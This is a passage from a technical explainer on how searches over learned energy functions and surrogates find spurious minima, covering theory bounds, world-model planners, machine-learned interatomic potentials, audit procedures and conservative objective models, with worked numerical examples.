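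The gradient of the error has length 0.01 × √10,000 = 1. A step of length 1 in the opposite direction changes each coordinate by only 0.01, which lowers the energy by 0.0001 per coordinate and by 1 in total. A step of length 1 in a random direction typically changes the energy by about 0.01. The best of a million random steps lowers it by about 0.05, and finding one that lowers it by 0.5 would take more than 10⁶⁰⁰ tries.

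Real progress has to compete with this. If the true energy has a slope of length 0.5 in other directions, a small gradient step divides the predicted improvement in the ratio of the squared lengths, 0.25 to 1. Only 20% of it is real. The fraction has the same form as v/(v + s²), but it depends on the number of irrelevant directions:

| Irrelevant directions | Length of the error's gradient | Real share of the predicted improvement |
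|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 96% |
| 2,500 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 20% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.25% |

The model is equally accurate in each separate direction in all four rows.

So far the error wastes effort but does no damage, because the true energy doesn't change in the irrelevant directions. Off a data manifold it usually rises. Suppose that it rises by 0.1 times the squared distance moved in those 10,000 directions, and that the model has missed this completely. A straight path along the model's gradient then has the following effect:

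| Distance moved | Predicted change in energy | True change in energy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.1 | −0.14 |
| 1.4 | −1.6 | −0.16 |
| 3 | −3.4 | +0.05 |
| 10 | −11.2 | +5.8 |

The search helps at first because the real slope outweighs the curvature over short distances. The best stopping distance is 1.4, but the predicted energy does not indicate this.

While the slopes stay roughly constant, the total drop in energy that comes from the error is

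number of steps × step size × number of directions × (slope error per direction)².

This product measures how strongly a search minimizes better than any one of its factors does. Fifty steps of size 0.02 are exactly as strong as one step of size 1, and a step count that is safe for 100 directions can be far too large for 10,000. In a real network the slopes change during the search, so the drop may grow more slowly than the formula implies. Still, readers can learn very little from a report that a search "ran for only 50 steps" unless they also know the step size and the dimension.

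The choice of optimizer also affects how much of the decrease in energy is real. Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, rescales the gradient in each coordinate, so the first step moves every coordinate by the same amount, however small its slope. If the real slope of 0.5 lies in a single coordinate, an Adam step of 0.01 per coordinate lowers the energy by 0.005 through that coordinate and by a total of 1 through the 10,000 irrelevant ones. The real share of the decrease falls from 20% with plain gradient descent to about 0.5%.

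Repeated refitting makes the cross-entropy method a much stronger minimizer than a single round of random selection with the same number of evaluations. With Tian and colleagues' settings, each of the 30 rounds keeps the best 30 of 300 samples, which lowers the mean energy by about 1.75 times its current spread. The spread shrinks slowly if an action sequence has 50 numbers, the energy has the same slope in each, and the method refits each number's spread separately. Over 30 rounds, the mean energy then falls by roughly 40 times its initial spread, provided the slope stays the same that far out. The best of 9,000 independent draws would be only 3.8 times the initial spread below the initial mean.

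### Why low average error is not enough

These calculations assume particular errors. Two theory papers from 2026, with three authors in common, address more generally what a surrogate must get right for offline optimization to work.

*Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) begins with impossibility results that Eric Balkanski, Yaron Singer and co-workers proved earlier. One concerns a class of convex (bowl-shaped) functions with values between 0 and 1. A model can learn these functions with low average error from a reasonable number of samples, and an ordinary algorithm can minimize them quickly if it can query the true function. However, in high dimensions, no method that has only the samples can guarantee a value much less than ½ above the minimum, whatever distribution the samples come from. The samples determine the value of almost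 every candidate, but with high probability they don't reveal the part of the function's structure that determines where the minimum is.

This rules out a general guarantee based on average error, but the functions are worst cases built for the proof, and real design problems may be easier. The theorem is also about good minima that the data don't reveal, though a similar argument applies to spurious ones. Suppose the model is exact except in a region that holds one candidate in a million, where it wrongly assigns an energy of 0. Its average error is at most 0.000001, but a search for the lowest energy can still end in that region.

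### Ranking losses and distance from the data

Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, propose training on order instead of values, since a search needs to know only which designs are better. They call a design near-optimal if its true value is within ε of the best. Their ranking error is the probability that the surrogate fails to put a random near-optimal design above a random worse one. They derive an upper bound on it for a surrogate that learns from ranked pairs:

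ranking error ≤ training loss + complexity term + sampling term + mismatch.

The complexity term grows with the flexibility of the network, and the sampling term shrinks with more data. The mismatch measures how differently the loss behaves on the training pairs and on the pairs that matter. For a surrogate trained by regression, the corresponding bound is

ranking error ≤ (8/γ²) × (mean squared error + complexity term + sampling term),

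where γ is the smallest difference in true value between a near-optimal design and a worse one. Lyu and colleagues conclude that ranking has provably better guarantees when γ is small and the mismatch is moderate.

The proofs don't fully support this conclusion. The regression bound has no mismatch term because its proof assumes the training data is an equal mixture of near-optimal and worse designs, but offline data sets often have no near-optimal designs. Also, if true values vary continuously, some worse designs will normally be only just outside the near-optimal set, so the gap γ is zero and the regression bound is infinite. An infinite upper bound gives no information about how well regression performs.

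A low ranking error doesn't guarantee a good search result either, because averaging over pairs of designs hides a spurious optimum just as averaging over predictions does. If the surrogate ranks one bad design in a million above all the others, the ranking error can be as low as one in a million, but the top-ranked design is bad.

To interpret the mismatch, Lyu and colleagues assume that a smooth version of the ranking loss changes by at most L per unit of distance between designs. They can then bound the mismatch by L times the distance between two distributions, and bound that distance by the average distance from near-optimal designs to the data, plus other terms. They infer that offline optimization is fundamentally unreliable when the good designs are far from the data. This is plausible, and it agrees with their test on a function of two variables. They trained on the worst 60% of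 designs, and the ranking error rose with distance from the data for all three training methods.

An upper bound that grows with distance doesn't prove that the error grows, though, and this one may be too loose to be useful. The paper's proof sets one of the other terms, described as typically small in practice, equal to the full diameter of the region that the data occupy. A ranking error is a probability and can't exceed 1, so the bound is trivially true once L times that diameter reaches 1. L can easily be large for a neural network unless training limits the network's slopes.

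Lyu and colleagues also tested a method that concentrates on pairs containing a high-scoring design. It had the best average rank of the methods compared across five standard design tasks, ahead of an earlier ranking method, but on every task the difference between the two methods' average scores was smaller than the earlier method's reported variation. The score was the best true value among 128 proposed designs, so the other 127 could all be spurious optima without lowering it. The results are therefore weak evidence about how often a ranking surrogate misleads a search.

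### Accuracy along the search path

Qian and colleagues offer a condition that is sufficient: the surrogate must be accurate at the points that the search visits. For gradient descent, suppose the true function is convex, its gradient is never longer than G, and the search stays in a region of diameter D. If the learned gradient differs from the true one by at most ζ at every visited point, then after T steps of a suitable size the average of the visited points has a true energy within

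(G + ζ)D/√T + ζD

of the minimum. More steps reduce the first term but leave the second unchanged. Under these assumptions, the guarantee never gets worse as the search continues.

Each assumption can fail in practice. The true energy in a design or planning problem is rarely convex. The theorem's step size shrinks as the planned number of steps grows, but practitioners often keep it fixed. The limit ζ applies to the length of the whole error vector, so small errors in many directions add up, and a slope error of 0.01 in each of 10,000 directions makes ζ equal to 1. If ζ is as large as G, the guarantee is useless, because the true energy can't vary by more than GD across the region.

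Qian and colleagues prove similar results for searches that compare values instead of following gradients. One result covers a greedy search that builds a set one item at a time, where each further item adds less, as when placing sensors to cover an area. With exact values, a search that chooses 100 items is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible value. If the learned values are off by up to 1% along the path, the guarantee falls to 31%, and with 1,000 items it falls to about 5%. Actual results may be much better, but the guarantee weakens as a search makes more decisions with the same small error.

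The condition is also hard to verify. The path depends on the learned function, so nobody knows which points matter until after training. Checking the surrogate at those points then requires true values or gradients that an offline data set doesn't contain. Qian and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Their practical method builds artificial paths of improving designs from the fixed data and trains on them, and they describe its connection to the theorems as motivation rather than formal implication.

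## Testing whether a search ends in a spurious minimum

A learned energy must be accurate at the points a search visits. The most direct way to check this is to run the search on a set of test problems, such as pairs of starting positions and goals for a planner, and evaluate some of the visited points with the reference objective.

1. Run the search on every problem with its usual settings, and save the candidate it would return after each step.
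2. Evaluate the saved candidates with the reference objective. If that costs too much, evaluate a sample of problems and steps, but always include the last step.
3. Plot the median predicted cost and the median true cost against the number of steps.
4. Count the problems that the search solves at any step, and how many of these the final candidate fails.

The two curves together suggest what is going on:

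| Predicted cost | True cost | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps falling | Keeps falling | More search still helps |
| Keeps falling | Levels off | Further gains are model error |
| Keeps falling | Falls, then rises | The search is moving into a spurious minimum |
| Stops at a high value | Stays high | The search is trapped, or there is no good candidate |

Evaluating only the final candidates would not show whether the search never found a solution or found one and then moved away from it. If the final candidate fails but has lower energy than an earlier one that succeeded, the error is in the learned energy function.

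### A planner that gets worse as it searches

Tian and colleagues ran this test on planners that use world models. Their main case is Wall, the task of moving through a door into another room. The world model, DINO-WM, predicts one state for each block of five actions, and a plan has five blocks. On each of 148 problems, they ran the cross-entropy method for its usual 30 rounds of 300 candidates. After every round, they carried out the method's current plan in a simulator.

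The success rate rose to 0.56 after 11 rounds, then fell to 0.39 after 30 and to 0.28 when the search continued to 60. The predicted cost kept falling, while the true cost rose after round 11.

A second world model, LeWM, showed a milder form of the same failure when tested on 200 problems per task. Success fell from a peak of 0.68 to 0.64 on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, and from a peak of 0.80 to 0.77 on TwoRoom, another navigation task. Across the three tasks, the search lowered the predicted cost by a factor of 30 to 200, so someone who saw only the predictions would have thought the search was going very well.

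Tian and colleagues define the *adversarial rate* as the share of problems the final plan fails, out of those the search solved in at least one round. On Wall, the search solved 122 problems in at least one round and the final plan failed 64 of them, a rate of 52%. The best single round solved about 83 problems and the final plan solved 58, so the decline from that round accounts for about 25 of the 64 losses. The rest come from turnover, as the search gains some problems and loses others between rounds. A planner whose success varied randomly between rounds would have a high adversarial rate without getting worse over time, so the rate is best read together with the success curve.

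The losses from turnover still come from errors in the energy. On all 61 Wall problems that allowed a comparison, the failing plan had a lower predicted cost than the plan that had worked.

To measure how much of the predicted improvement was real, the researchers also carried out 50 candidates from the same round and compared their predicted and true costs. At round 10, on average, 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates appeared in their true costs. At round 20 only 44% did, so by then the search was selecting candidates mostly on model error.

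### The cause on Wall

The Wall model had learned from faulty data. In the recorded images the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but in the stored positions it moves only one. The model's validation loss looked normal, but the model underestimated by half how far an action moves the agent, and the adversarial plans used actions that were too large.

A simplified one-dimensional example shows how this error can make success rise and then fall. Suppose the goal is 10 units away and each unit of action moves the agent 2 units, but the model predicts only 1.

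| Total action in the plan | Predicted distance to goal | True distance to goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 2.5 | 7.5 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 7.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

A search that starts with small actions and gradually increases them passes the correct plan halfway through. It ends as far from the goal as it began, with a predicted cost of zero.

Tian and colleagues confirmed the cause by training the model further on corrected positions. The adversarial rate fell from 52% to 5%, and success after 30 rounds rose from 0.39 to 0.82. On a subset of 50 problems, success was 0.84 with the corrected labels but only 0.42 with extra training on the original labels, so the improvement came from the correction.

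The Wall result is strong evidence that a long search can find an error that ordinary validation misses, but the size of the effect comes from one unusually consistent mistake in the data. The 16% adversarial rate on Cube may be a better guide to a world model without such a fault, although one task is weak evidence.

### Why clipping and novelty scores miss bad plans

One remedy is to clip every action to the range seen in the training data. On Wall, clipping raised success from 0.39 to 0.52, but the final plan still failed on 37% of the problems that the search had solved. On TwoRoom, it cut the adversarial rate from 7% to 1% but also lowered success from 0.77 to 0.70, presumably because some good plans need large actions. On Cube, only 3% of the actions were out of range before clipping, and clipping left the adversarial rate at 16% because the bad plans combined ordinary actions into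 sequences that the model mispredicts.

Another remedy is to reject plans whose predicted states look unlike the training data. Tian and colleagues tested how well several measures of this dissimilarity separate failing plans from successful ones. For each measure, they computed the probability that a random failing plan scores higher than a random successful one. This probability is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

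| Score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance from predicted end to nearest training state | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best other novelty score | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Best score based on the actions | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The distance from a plan's predicted ending to the training data is not a reliable test for a spurious minimum. The search optimizes the predicted ending to match the goal, which is a real image, so any plan with a low predicted cost has a realistic predicted ending, whether or not the plan works. On Wall, all but one of the adversarial plans had a predicted ending as close to the training data as a real frame.

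### Thirteen planners, and CEM against MPPI

Tian and colleagues repeated the test on 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, including a third world model, JEPA-WM. In seven combinations, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems the search had solved, compared with at most 8% in the other six. They conclude that only the planners in those seven combinations need repair.

The division between the combinations at 14% and 8% is uncertain. The first lost 15 of 104 solved problems and the second lost 15 of 178, so their 95% confidence intervals, about 9–22% and 5–13%, overlap. The researchers suggest starting with about 50 problems, which is enough to detect a rate like the one on Wall but not to distinguish 8% from 14%.

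Some of the combinations used *model predictive path integral control* (MPPI) instead of the cross-entropy method (CEM). MPPI averages all the samples, with weights that fall exponentially as the predicted cost rises, whereas CEM keeps only the best few. MPPI did no better than CEM in any of the four direct comparisons, although its softer weighting might be expected to make it less prone to exploit errors. It lost 68% of the solved problems on Wall with DINO-WM (CEM lost 52%), 32% on Wall with JEPA-WM (CEM 14%), 17% on Cube (CEM 16%) and 7% on TwoRoom (the same as CEM).

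Lowering the validation loss didn't help either. Re-estimating some of the TwoRoom model's internal statistics cut its validation loss from 0.066 to 0.012, but CEM's adversarial rate rose from 7% to 10%.

### The round-trip check

Besides its predicted ending, a plan specifies the actions that are supposed to produce each predicted state. Tian and colleagues use these actions to repair the planners without retraining the world model. They train a small second network, g, on pairs of consecutive real states to estimate the actions between them. They then apply g to a candidate plan's predicted states and compare its estimates with the planned actions.

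The states before and after a block of five actions don't determine the individual actions. In a navigation task, five moves of one unit can end in the same place as one move of five units followed by four pauses. The network therefore estimates only the sum of the actions in a block. On TwoRoom, it explained 96% of the variance in the sum, while a network trained to predict the individual actions did no better than always predicting their average.

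If ẑ₀, ẑ₁, … are the predicted states and s(aₜ) is the sum of the actions in block t, the mismatch of a plan with H blocks is

r(a) = (1/H) Σₜ ‖g(ẑₜ, ẑₜ₊₁) − s(aₜ)‖²,

and the planner minimizes the predicted cost plus λ·r(a). The weight λ adjusts in every round, so that the penalty's influence on the ranking doesn't depend on the units. The penalized planner prefers a good plan to a bad one if λ times the difference in mismatch is larger than the bad plan's advantage in predicted cost. For example, if the bad plan's predicted cost is lower by 1.5 and its mismatch is higher by 2, any λ above 0.75 is enough.

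This can work even though no score reliably separates good plans from bad ones across problems. The planner only compares plans for the same problem, so the penalty only has to be usually larger for bad plans than for good ones.

On Wall the check raised success after 30 rounds from 0.39 to 0.76 and cut the adversarial rate to 10%. Several alternatives did worse:

| Method on Wall | Success of the final plan |
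|---|---|
| CEM alone | 0.39 |
| Clipped actions | 0.52 |
| CEM stopped at its best round | 0.56 |
| Penalty for disagreement among five world models | 0.61 |
| Check on individual actions | 0.64 |
| Round-trip check | 0.76 |

The check added between 0.2% and 3.1% to the planning time. The following table gives the results for all 13 combinations, ordered by adversarial rate.

| World model and task | Planner | Solved at some round | Lost by the end | Success alone | Success with check |
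|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 111 | 75 (68%) | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| DINO-WM, Wall | CEM | 122 | 64 (52%) | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| LeWM, Reacher | CEM | 137 | 64 (47%) | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 110 | 35 (32%) | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| LeWM, Cube | MPPI | 151 | 25 (17%) | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| LeWM, Cube | CEM | 152 | 25 (16%) | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | CEM | 104 | 15 (14%) | 0.71 | 0.75 |
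| LeWM, PushT | CEM | 178 | 15 (8%) | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| LeWM, TwoRoom | CEM | 165 | 12 (7%) | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| LeWM, TwoRoom | MPPI | 185 | 13 (7%) | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| JEPA-WM, PushT | CEM | 48 | 3 (6%) | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| DINO-WM, PushT | CEM | 46 | 0 (0%) | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze | CEM | 50 | 0 (0%) | 1.00 | 0.92 |

Success rose in all seven combinations with a high adversarial rate, and the rise was statistically significant in five. None of the other six improved significantly, and success fell in five of them. Some of these falls may be due to chance. On PointMaze, for example, the planner went from solving all 50 problems to solving 46, and four losses with no gains give a p-value of 0.125. The fall from 0.67 to 0.52 on PushT with JEPA-WM is harder to attribute to chance. The penalty probably rejects some good plans in every combination, so it is worth using only if the search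 is also finding many bad ones. Tian and colleagues recommend leaving planners with a low adversarial rate as they are.

The gain on Reacher, a task with a jointed arm, was small even though its adversarial rate was 47%. The sum of the joint forces in a block predicts the arm's final position less well than the sum of the moves predicts the final position in a navigation task.

The check may also weaken as the search gets stronger, because the penalty is itself a learned function and a long enough search can find plans for which both networks are wrong. With 60 rounds instead of 30, success with the check fell from 0.76 to 0.65 on Wall but rose from 0.79 to 0.82 on Cube.

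A robot normally replans as it acts, which can hide the problem. On Wall, the released procedure stops each search after 10 rounds, just before the decline begins, and allows a second plan. Under this procedure, CEM solved 88% of the problems alone and 89% with the check. On Cube, the check still helped with replanning, raising success from 70% to 81%. A high success rate with replanning is therefore weak evidence that a single long search on the same model would avoid a spurious minimum.

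### Unphysical minima in learned interatomic potentials

Learned interatomic potentials are networks that predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the forces on the atoms. The reference objective is a quantum-mechanical calculation, usually density functional theory (DFT), which is slow but can be run on any arrangement. Chemists search for energy minima because they correspond to stable structures.

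Morrow, Gardner and Deringer (2022), in *How to validate machine-learned interatomic potentials*, distinguish two ways a learned energy function can be qualitatively wrong. A false maximum keeps a simulation from reaching a real structure. A false minimum attracts the simulation to a structure that shouldn't exist, which it can't easily leave even if the energy is accurate everywhere else.

They also give an example of a misleading average error. Two candidate potentials for silicon had energy errors of 11.5 and 8.4 meV per atom on liquid structures. The one with the lower error failed entirely in a simulation that melted and cooled the material, while the other worked. The failed potential's force errors, measured on snapshots from a realistic simulation, did reveal the problem. Force errors matter for a search because it follows the slopes of the energy, which are the forces.

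To test a potential more broadly, Morrow and colleagues suggest relaxing thousands of random structures to their nearest minima. Recalculating the energies with DFT, both at the minima and at points along the way, then applies the step-by-step test to atoms.

Cărare, Thiemann and colleagues (2025), in *Global properties of the energy landscape*, compared the full set of minima of learned potentials with a reference. They used DFT to map the energy landscapes of six small molecules, including ethanol and aspirin, which took more than 100,000 processor hours. The map contains 28 minima and 67 transition states, the saddle points between neighbouring minima. They then searched each learned potential 20 times per molecule from different starting structures. The searches changed a structure only by rotating parts of the molecule around its bonds, and then let it relax.

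Rotation shouldn't break or form bonds, so the researchers counted a minimum as unphysical if its pattern of bonds differed from that of the molecule's most stable form, or if a hydrogen atom had more than one bond. This test needs no new DFT calculations. All seven learned potentials they examined had unphysical minima. The same search on GFN2-xTB, a simplified quantum-mechanical method, found none, so the search procedure alone doesn't produce them.

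Adding training data reduced the networks' errors but gave them more unphysical minima. The original training sets came from simulations at a fixed temperature, which mostly stay near a few minima. Cărare and colleagues added up to 450 structures per molecule from the paths between minima and retrained three types of network. For one of these, MACE, the typical error on path structures fell from 547 to 20 meV for aspirin and from 159 to 2.6 meV for salicylic acid. The retrained networks also reproduced more of the real minima. The researchers suggest that the additional data led to more unphysical minima by making the learned energy rougher.

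All the added data came from real paths, so none of it directly trained the network to assign high energy to broken molecules. The network can have lower error on these paths and still make new errors elsewhere. A different remedy is to retrain on the structures that a search finds, which adds data where the errors are.

The count of unphysical minima doesn't measure how much they would harm a search for the lowest energy, since only those below the real minima would mislead a strong search. The bonding test also misses false minima that have the correct bonds. After the researchers removed the unphysical structures, every potential still had minima that matched none in the DFT map. The test can also flag real minima. Malonaldehyde, one of the six molecules, has another stable form with a hydrogen atom in a different place, which the study leaves out. A potential that correctly had a minimum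 for that form would fail the test.

### Separating false instabilities from real ones

Only the reference calculation can settle such cases, and it need not take much compute. Liu, Wang and Shen (2026), in *Local topology hallucinations in universal machine-learned interatomic potentials*, studied how false minima arise near real ones in MACE, CHGNet and M3GNet, three widely used potentials for crystals. At a stable structure, the energy curves upwards in every direction. If the learned energy wrongly curves downwards in some direction, the structure appears unstable, and a search moves away from it to one side or the other. The search may then settle in one of two minima that don't exist in the reference.

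Two reference calculations are enough to check one such direction. One moves the atoms by h = 0.01 Å along the suspicious direction u, the other by the same distance the opposite way, and the curvature is

k = −(F₊ − F₋)·u / 2h,

where F₊ and F₋ are the forces at the two displaced structures. A clearly positive k means that the forces push the atoms back, so the instability is false. A clearly negative k means that it is real.

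In a test on 18 new structures, the potentials predicted instability in 12 directions. Reference calculations showed that three of these were unstable and nine were stable. They also confirmed the stability of all six control directions that the potentials had predicted to be stable. The test used 36 displaced calculations, whereas mapping the curvature in every direction would have taken 780.

Comparing several potentials with one another takes even less computation, but it didn't work. When two of the three potentials predicted a stable direction and one disagreed, the majority was right in 55 of 57 cases. When two predicted an unstable direction, the majority was right in only 5 of 56. Even unanimous predictions of instability were right in 5 of 14 cases. The three potentials make similar errors in similar directions, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

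Part of this difference probably comes from how the researchers chose the directions. They started from structures where nearly every direction is stable in the reference (41 of 42 in their first sample) and picked the directions with the lowest predicted curvature, so the optimizer's curse applies here too. The success rate of 5 in 56 therefore doesn't apply to predictions of instability in general, but it is relevant to searches for new minima that follow the most unstable direction away from a known structure.

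Liu and colleagues then used DFT to relax ten minima that the potentials had produced in this way. Nine returned to the structure that the search had started from. In the crystal LiGe₂S, for instance, MACE had two minima with a barrier of about 12 meV per atom between them, but both relaxed to the same structure in DFT. In a control case, NaSi₄, DFT also had two distinct minima, so the procedure doesn't always merge separate minima.

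The two tests measure different things, and one can't always replace the other. In one follow-up, a direction was stable at the starting structure according to the reference, but a larger displacement still led to a distinct real minimum. This can happen because curvature describes only very small movements.

If the aim is to find one good structure, these false minima are less harmful than the bad plans on Wall, because relaxing the result with DFT leads back to a real minimum. They matter much more when counting the stable forms of a material or predicting how it changes between them.

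### When reference evaluations are scarce

Many users can run only a few dozen reference evaluations, and these should go to candidates that the search selects, not to random ones. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (Ma and Zhao, 2026) proposes an audit made of repeated rounds. In each round, the user draws a pool of candidates, picks the one the surrogate predicts to be best, and measures it. The round fails if the candidate's true value falls short of its predicted value by more than a tolerance chosen in advance.

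The required number of rounds follows from simple probability. If the true failure rate is ρ, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent rounds is (1 − ρ)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after n clean rounds:

| Rounds without a failure | Failure rates excluded with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | Above 26% |
| 30 | Above 9.5% |
| 60 | Above 4.9% |
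| 120 | Above 2.5% |
| 300 | Above 1% |

Measuring random candidates is far less efficient than measuring the winners. If a surrogate overestimates a share p of all candidates and selects from pools of 100, then in the worst case the share of winners it overestimates is nearly 100p. To guarantee that this share is at most 1%, we would have to show that p is below 0.0001, which takes about 30,000 random measurements without finding an overestimated candidate.

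Measuring random candidates can also mislead researchers about which surrogate to trust. Ma and Zhao tested surrogates on three design tasks for which they knew the true value of every candidate. Two linear models, trained the same way on the same task, overestimated 24.7% and 25.2% of random candidates. With pools of 1,000, one never selected an overestimated candidate and the other always did. The result depends on whether the overestimated candidates also have the highest predictions, and a random sample rarely includes the candidates with the highest predictions.

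Standard measures of accuracy had a similar weakness. Across 72 surrogates trained on poor designs from a set of neural network architectures, the rank correlation between R² (the share of variance explained) and the loss from trusting the surrogate's choice was only 0.33. After 120 audit rounds, a statistic based on the selected candidates had a correlation of 0.80 with the same loss. It makes sense that imitating the search predicts its result, but it is useful that so few rounds are enough.

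The number of evaluations the audit needs depends heavily on what it must guarantee. In Ma and Zhao's experiments, showing that winners usually meet a certain minimum value took about 250 evaluations or fewer. Showing that the winner is nearly always close to the best candidate in a pool of 100 took at least 5,990, with a permitted failure rate of 10%. They prove that no other kind of audit can provide this second guarantee with substantially fewer evaluations in the worst case. Their statistic for it is also conservative, and even a perfect surrogate can fail this audit on some tasks. Failure therefore doesn't prove that a surrogate is bad.

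An audit applies to one trained model and one way of generating candidates, so it has to be repeated with new reference evaluations if the model is retrained or the candidates change. The surrogate's predictions must never be counted as measurements. Ma and Zhao construct a case in which a procedure that allows this certifies the worse of two candidates with certainty, without any true evaluations.

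Their theorems cover selection from pools, not gradient searches or planners that revise a plan over many rounds. The calculation in the table still applies to these methods if each trial is a complete search on a fresh problem, because it only requires independent trials. But the result holds only for searches of the same length. On Wall, an audit of 11-round plans would not have revealed the problem with 60-round plans.

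With about 100 evaluations, a user could run the search on 50 problems and evaluate two candidates for each, one from partway through the search and one from the end. If the earlier candidate succeeds and the final one fails on 10 problems, and the reverse happens on one, the p-value is about 0.01, which is good evidence that the later steps are doing harm. The 50 evaluations of final candidates also count as 50 rounds of the audit.

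Someone who needs only one good design can skip estimating the failure rate and instead save the designs along the search path, measure a few, and keep the one that measures best. If the true objective falls to a single minimum along the path and then rises, and the measurements are precise, they can find the best of 1,000 saved designs with about 15 measurements by repeatedly narrowing the interval that contains it. If the measurements are noisy, the best result will again tend to look better than the design really is, so that design is worth measuring a second time.

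## Training the model to be pessimistic where the search goes

If a search ends in a spurious minimum and no new measurements are possible, an engineer can still change the surrogate. Trabucco and colleagues train their conservative objective model (COM) with a penalty on high predictions at the points that a gradient search reaches.

### The training procedure

A COM predicts a value f(x) that the search tries to raise, so its energy is E = −f. Trabucco and colleagues first rescale the designs and their measured values y to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each training update then has three steps:

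1. Draw a batch of designs from the data.
2. Start at each design and take 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current f.
3. Adjust the network's weights to reduce the loss below, treating the end points of the ascent as fixed.

loss = ½ · mean of (f(x) − y)² over the data + α · (mean of f at the end points − mean of f at the data)

The squared-error term is ordinary regression. The penalty lowers f at the end points of the search and raises it at the data. Without the part that raises f at the data, training would also lower the predictions for real designs, because a network's outputs at neighbouring points tend to move together. The weight α sets how much the penalty counts relative to the squared error.

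The bracket is the average improvement that the surrogate predicts for a 50-step search. It is zero or positive if the steps are small enough, because gradient ascent then never lowers f. The penalty pushes this predicted improvement towards zero whether or not it is real. Only the regression term distinguishes real improvements from spurious ones, and only where there are data.

The best α varies from task to task, and in the offline setting there are no new measurements to tune it with. Trabucco and colleagues therefore put a limit τ on the predicted improvement:

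mean of f at the end points − mean of f at the data ≤ τ

Training raises α when the predicted improvement is above τ and lowers α when it is below. The value of τ is 0.5 for every task with continuous designs and 2.0 for every task with discrete designs, such as DNA sequences. Because of the rescaling, τ is in standard deviations of the measured values.

After training, the search starts from the best design in the data, takes 50 steps, as in training, and returns the last point. Using the same number of steps keeps the search in the region where training has applied the penalty. This region can be large. For a continuous design of d numbers, the step size is 0.05√d, so 50 steps would cover a distance of 2.5√d if the gradient had length 1 throughout. A typical rescaled design is only about √d from the average one.

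The main cost is training time, since every update needs 50 rounds of gradient computation before the weights change.

### One update on the two-variable example

In the earlier regression example, the model is E(x) = (x₁ − 1)² + a·x₂ + b·x₂², and the true energy is (x₁ − 1)² + 10x₂². All the data lie on the line x₂ = 0, so regression leaves a and b at their initial values, which here are a = 0.5 and b = 0. The ascent takes 50 steps of size 0.16.

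Ascent on f = −E moves x₁ to 1, its correct value. It also lowers x₂ by 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.08 at every step, so it ends at x₂ = −4. The predicted energy there is −2, but the true energy is 160.

The penalty raises E at this end point and lowers it at the data. The derivatives of E with respect to a and b, x₂ and x₂², are zero at the data, so only the end point matters. If the learning rate times α is 0.01, the update gives

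a = 0.5 + 0.01 × (−4) = 0.46

b = 0 + 0.01 × 16 = 0.16.

The predicted energy at x₂ = −4 rises from −2 to 0.72. The model now has a minimum at x₂ = −0.46/0.32, or about −1.44, and the next 50 steps of ascent stop just short of it, near −1.33. The true energy there is about 18 instead of 160. Repeating the update continues the improvement:

| Updates | a | b | x₂ at the end of the ascent | True energy there |
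|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | −4 | 160 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.16 | −1.33 | 18 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.25 | −0.73 | 5.4 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.36 | −0.13 | 0.17 |

The model achieves this without any measurements off the line, but it does not learn the true shape of the energy. As a approaches zero, ascent from the line stays closer to the line and the penalty has less to correct, so b settles near 0.36 although the true value is 10. At x₂ = −1, the final model predicts an energy about 0.3 higher than on the line, while the true difference is 10. A gradient search from the data will not go there, but a method that samples candidates widely, such as the cross-entropy method, might. That method would then have much less protection than the search used in training.

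### What the lower bound covers

Trabucco and colleagues prove that if α is large enough, the average of the surrogate f over the points where the search ends is no higher than the average true value of those points.

The proof follows how one update changes the prediction f(x) at a point x. The penalty lowers f(x) in proportion to the average similarity between x and the end points, and raises it in proportion to the average similarity between x and the data. The similarity of two points is the dot product of the gradients of f at those points with respect to the network's weights. In the example, the similarity of x₂ = −4 to itself is (−4)² + 16² = 272, and 0.01 × 272 = 2.72 is the rise in predicted energy from −2 to 0.72. Predictions hardly change at points that have very little similarity to the end points.

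The proof assumes that the network is extremely wide, so that each update changes its output almost linearly, and that there is a limit on how steep the true function can be. It also assumes some random noise in the end points, which the actual algorithm does not add.

Even if these assumptions hold, the bound applies to an average. Trabucco and colleagues claim in their introduction that COMs "never overestimate" values close to the data, which is stronger than the proposition. If the data contain 10,000 designs and the ascent from one of them reaches a point that the surrogate overrates by 1,000 standard deviations, the average rises by only 0.1 standard deviations. The final search starts from the best design in the data, which is unusual almost by definition. For the end point of this search, Trabucco and colleagues add to the bound an offset that grows with the steepness of the learned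 function and with the distance to the end points of other searches.

A large enough α may also nearly stop the search. Ascent never lowers f, so the average prediction at the end points is at least the average prediction at the data. If the network can add a constant to its output, its average prediction at the data will match the average measured value, because the penalty does not depend on that constant. So if the lower bound holds, the average true value of the end points is at least that of the data. If the data contain only the best possible designs, the bound can hold only if the search finds equally good designs or does not move.

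In the worked example, the bound fails after every update in the table. At the end point, the predicted energy due to x₂ is slightly below zero and the true one is above zero, so the surrogate is still too optimistic, but the damage falls from 160 to 0.17. A COM can therefore make a search much safer without being a true lower bound. The proposition is not a good reason to trust the predicted value of the final design.

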